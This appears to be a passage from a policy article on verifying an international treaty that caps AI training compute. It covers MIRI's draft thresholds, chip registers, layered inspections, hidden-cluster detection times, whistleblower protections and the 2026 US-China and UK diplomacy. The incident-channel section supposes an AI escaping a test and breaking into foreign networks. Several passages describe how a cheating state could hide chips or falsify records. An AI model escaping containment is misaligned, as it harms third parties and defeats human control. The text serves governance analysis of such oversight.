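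A cap on training avoids part of this problem. If it applies to both civilian and military projects, inspectors don't need to tell the two apart, though they must still distinguish training a model from running one. But the cap also blocks civilian uses that nobody objects to. Inspectors would still work near sensitive data, although *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could check compliance without making states or companies reveal secrets. No one has yet shown that such tools work against a government that is trying to cheat.

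### The proposed limits

Proposals for a cap on AI training go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft that borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a much fuller text. Under its terms, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI development short of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until it could proceed safely.

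The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. It measures chips against Nvidia's H100, an AI chip.

| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training that the bans allow | Above 10²² FLOP | Needs advance approval and monitoring |
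| Smaller training runs | Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping AI chips together or on one fast network | More than 16 H100s or equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Only at declared, monitored sites |

The treaty's main limit would have banned V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and released before the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, and set them low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

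They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. For the same reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI study, uses computing power as a stand-in for capability.

### How inspectors would check them

Such an agreement would start with declarations, as New START did. Within 120 days each country would bring its larger groups of chips into declared sites and submit a register of their location, type, quantity and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would still count until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that a government could not hide working chips by reporting them as broken.

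Other countries would then look for chips missing from the register. Large data centres are hard to hide, and governments can look for smaller ones by questioning technicians and following sales records. New chips are easier to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones and one Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine they all require. But China is building its own supply chain, so this advantage may shrink.

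How much a hidden cluster matters depends on its size. The table uses the draft's assumption that chips run at half their top speed.

| H100 chips | How easily others could find them | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for a run 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Legal without a declaration | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
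| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A thousand hidden chips could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two weeks, but would need about three years for a run a hundred times larger. Inspectors would have time to find the cluster if dangerous AI takes the larger run, but probably not if 10²⁴ FLOP is enough. The low limit is meant to leave a margin for this uncertainty.

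The last row poses a different problem, because a declared data centre could cross the limit in an afternoon. The United States or Russia would need many months to load more warheads onto its submarines, so about ten inspections a year at the other's missile bases could be useful. But inspectors would have to watch a large data centre continuously.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks for this purpose, so that a cheat who defeats one might still be caught by another. Some use the chips, for example to produce certificates of the work they have done. Others use equipment around the chips, such as network cable taps and power sensors. Inspectors could also rerun a random sample of the recorded work to see whether the results match. If 2 percent of the record were false, rerunning 150 randomly chosen pieces would expose the fraud 95 percent of the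 time.

Chips that can report on themselves and resist tampering by a government may take two to five years to develop. Until then, Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing access to the chips, and any chips whose use the inspectors could not verify would have to stay switched off. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of checking several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

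The draft provides for "challenge" inspections of suspected secret sites. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. But the council that orders them decides by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Baruch tried to abolish the veto and Moscow refused. This draft keeps one, which makes it easier to sign but harder to enforce. A refusal would at least alert the other side, which would still have its own spies and satellites.

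The remaining checks rely on people reporting violations. The draft would void any contract that forbids employees to report them, and would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum abroad. The nuclear inspection agreements contain no such protections.

The value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know the secret. If each person on a hidden project independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent with 100 people and 18 percent with ten. Whistleblowers are therefore a good safeguard against a large training project but a poor one against a small team looking for a better algorithm.

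### Can anyone count AI?

According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier study, governments would need to know where the AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting systems can do. Inspectors could count chips much as they counted missiles. Checking how owners use the chips is harder but looks possible. The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest when it comes to measuring what the systems can do.

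*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains why AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Nuclear checks rely on physical measurements that trained experts from any country can repeat. No comparable method detects a harmful ability in an AI system before it causes harm, and research into the inner workings of these systems has not produced evidence that all experts would accept. Seismologists could also check their scale against a 1988 explosion of known yield, but AI has no equivalent.

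METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that the models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

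Capping computing power instead of ability also leaves a loophole. Developers could use better algorithms to build more capable systems under the cap, much as both superpowers used MIRVs to add warheads under the 1972 cap on launchers.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 10²² after four years, and developers could then train it on 16 chips in a week without telling anyone. If the requirement fell by 90% each year, the same drop would take two years.

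AI progress seems to have accelerated. Using figures that OpenAI published in November 2026, METR calculated that the error of the company's models in predicting unseen code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The usual relationship between computing power and error would suggest a slowdown. The figures come from one company and one kind of test, but a treaty based on computing power would have to allow for jumps like this.

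Under the draft, each country would also ban research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, and inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, few enough to monitor. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a small team with ordinary computers might find a new approach. Training runs large enough to need approval could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research.

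Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because a limit on computing power alone would weaken every year. They could point to American law, which treats some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violated free speech. A ban covering much of computer science would face a harder legal fight.

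Small violations also matter more under an AI treaty. Ten hidden Russian warheads would hardly have mattered under New START, but Scher and colleagues think one superintelligence built anywhere could be as dangerous as a nuclear war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would not meet a standard of zero failures, since India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all have nuclear weapons. Nuclear inspections have worked well enough for a world that could survive some failures, so we can learn less from their record about a treaty that could not allow any.

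### Companies, copies and commercial value

Governments controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies develop most AI. This difference is less of an obstacle than it seems, because governments already inspect private industry. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant, and the Chemical Weapons Convention led Congress to pass a law binding chemical companies. The MIRI draft would let companies keep owning their data centres, although some smaller owners might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

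Copying is harder to deal with, because a government can destroy a missile in front of inspectors but cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of these were freely available. The draft accepts that people will keep using them and limits only how far anyone can train them further. If a model already released were dangerous, or could do AI research by itself, controls on training would come too late. Governments would then have to control who runs such models, which would require much more intrusive checks. This is a pressing objection to any plan that starts slowly, because METR has found that models are quickly getting better at AI research.

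Limiting AI would also mean giving up more than limiting nuclear weapons does. Zaidi and Dafoe note that AI, unlike a secure nuclear arsenal, has no obvious point at which more stops being useful. Its commercial and military rewards may keep growing, and so may the temptation to cheat.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty made restraint more attractive by promising its members peaceful nuclear technology. The draft similarly lets members buy AI chips and run existing models, but denies the chips to non-members. This would probably appeal most to countries that cannot build advanced AI themselves. The United States and China would give up the most, and Scher and colleagues accept that neither was worried enough in 2025 to agree to such a deal. Baker thinks governments may tolerate more burdensome checks as AI becomes a more urgent security problem.

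### Diplomacy in 2026

No government has proposed anything like the MIRI draft, but several have begun to discuss narrower measures.

| Step | Closest nuclear risk-reduction measure | What a treaty limit would add |
|---|---|---|
| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The 1963 hotline and the 1971 agreement to report accidents | A cap on training or chips |
| Trump and Xi's talk of AI guardrails, November 2026 | Joint statements that nobody can win a nuclear war | Written obligations and a way to check them |
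| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Accident notices, with some outside checks | Numbers for the checkers to check against |

The incident channel is the clearest counterpart to a nuclear measure. Axios reported that the United States announced it, along with the dialogue, after a summit in September. If an American company's AI escaped from a test and broke into Chinese networks, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and a prompt message could prevent retaliation. But such a message can fail to reach the right people, as Norway's notice of a rocket launch did in 1995, and the channel would also depend on companies telling their governments quickly.

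The Shenzhen talks in November produced less. Trump said that he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI, Reuters reported. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America no written statement from the talks included this. The United States and China had agreed on something similar for nuclear weapons in 2024. Such a promise limits how countries use the technology but not the technology itself, and outsiders could hardly tell whether either country was keeping it.

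Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered in September to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he called on nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The planned Manchester Compact would ask for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026).

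Independent checks would make the Compact more than a hotline. But without a numerical limit, inspectors would have to judge whether a system was safe enough, which nobody can yet measure reliably. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. In 1946, ten votes had no effect without the Soviet Union's.

Nuclear diplomacy also began with small steps. The hotline came nine years before the first limits on missile launchers, and Scher and colleagues propose a similar sequence, beginning with confidence-building and openness. A shared register of the largest computing clusters could be added to the Compact early. It would not limit computing, but it would give inspectors a list to check if governments later agreed on a cap.
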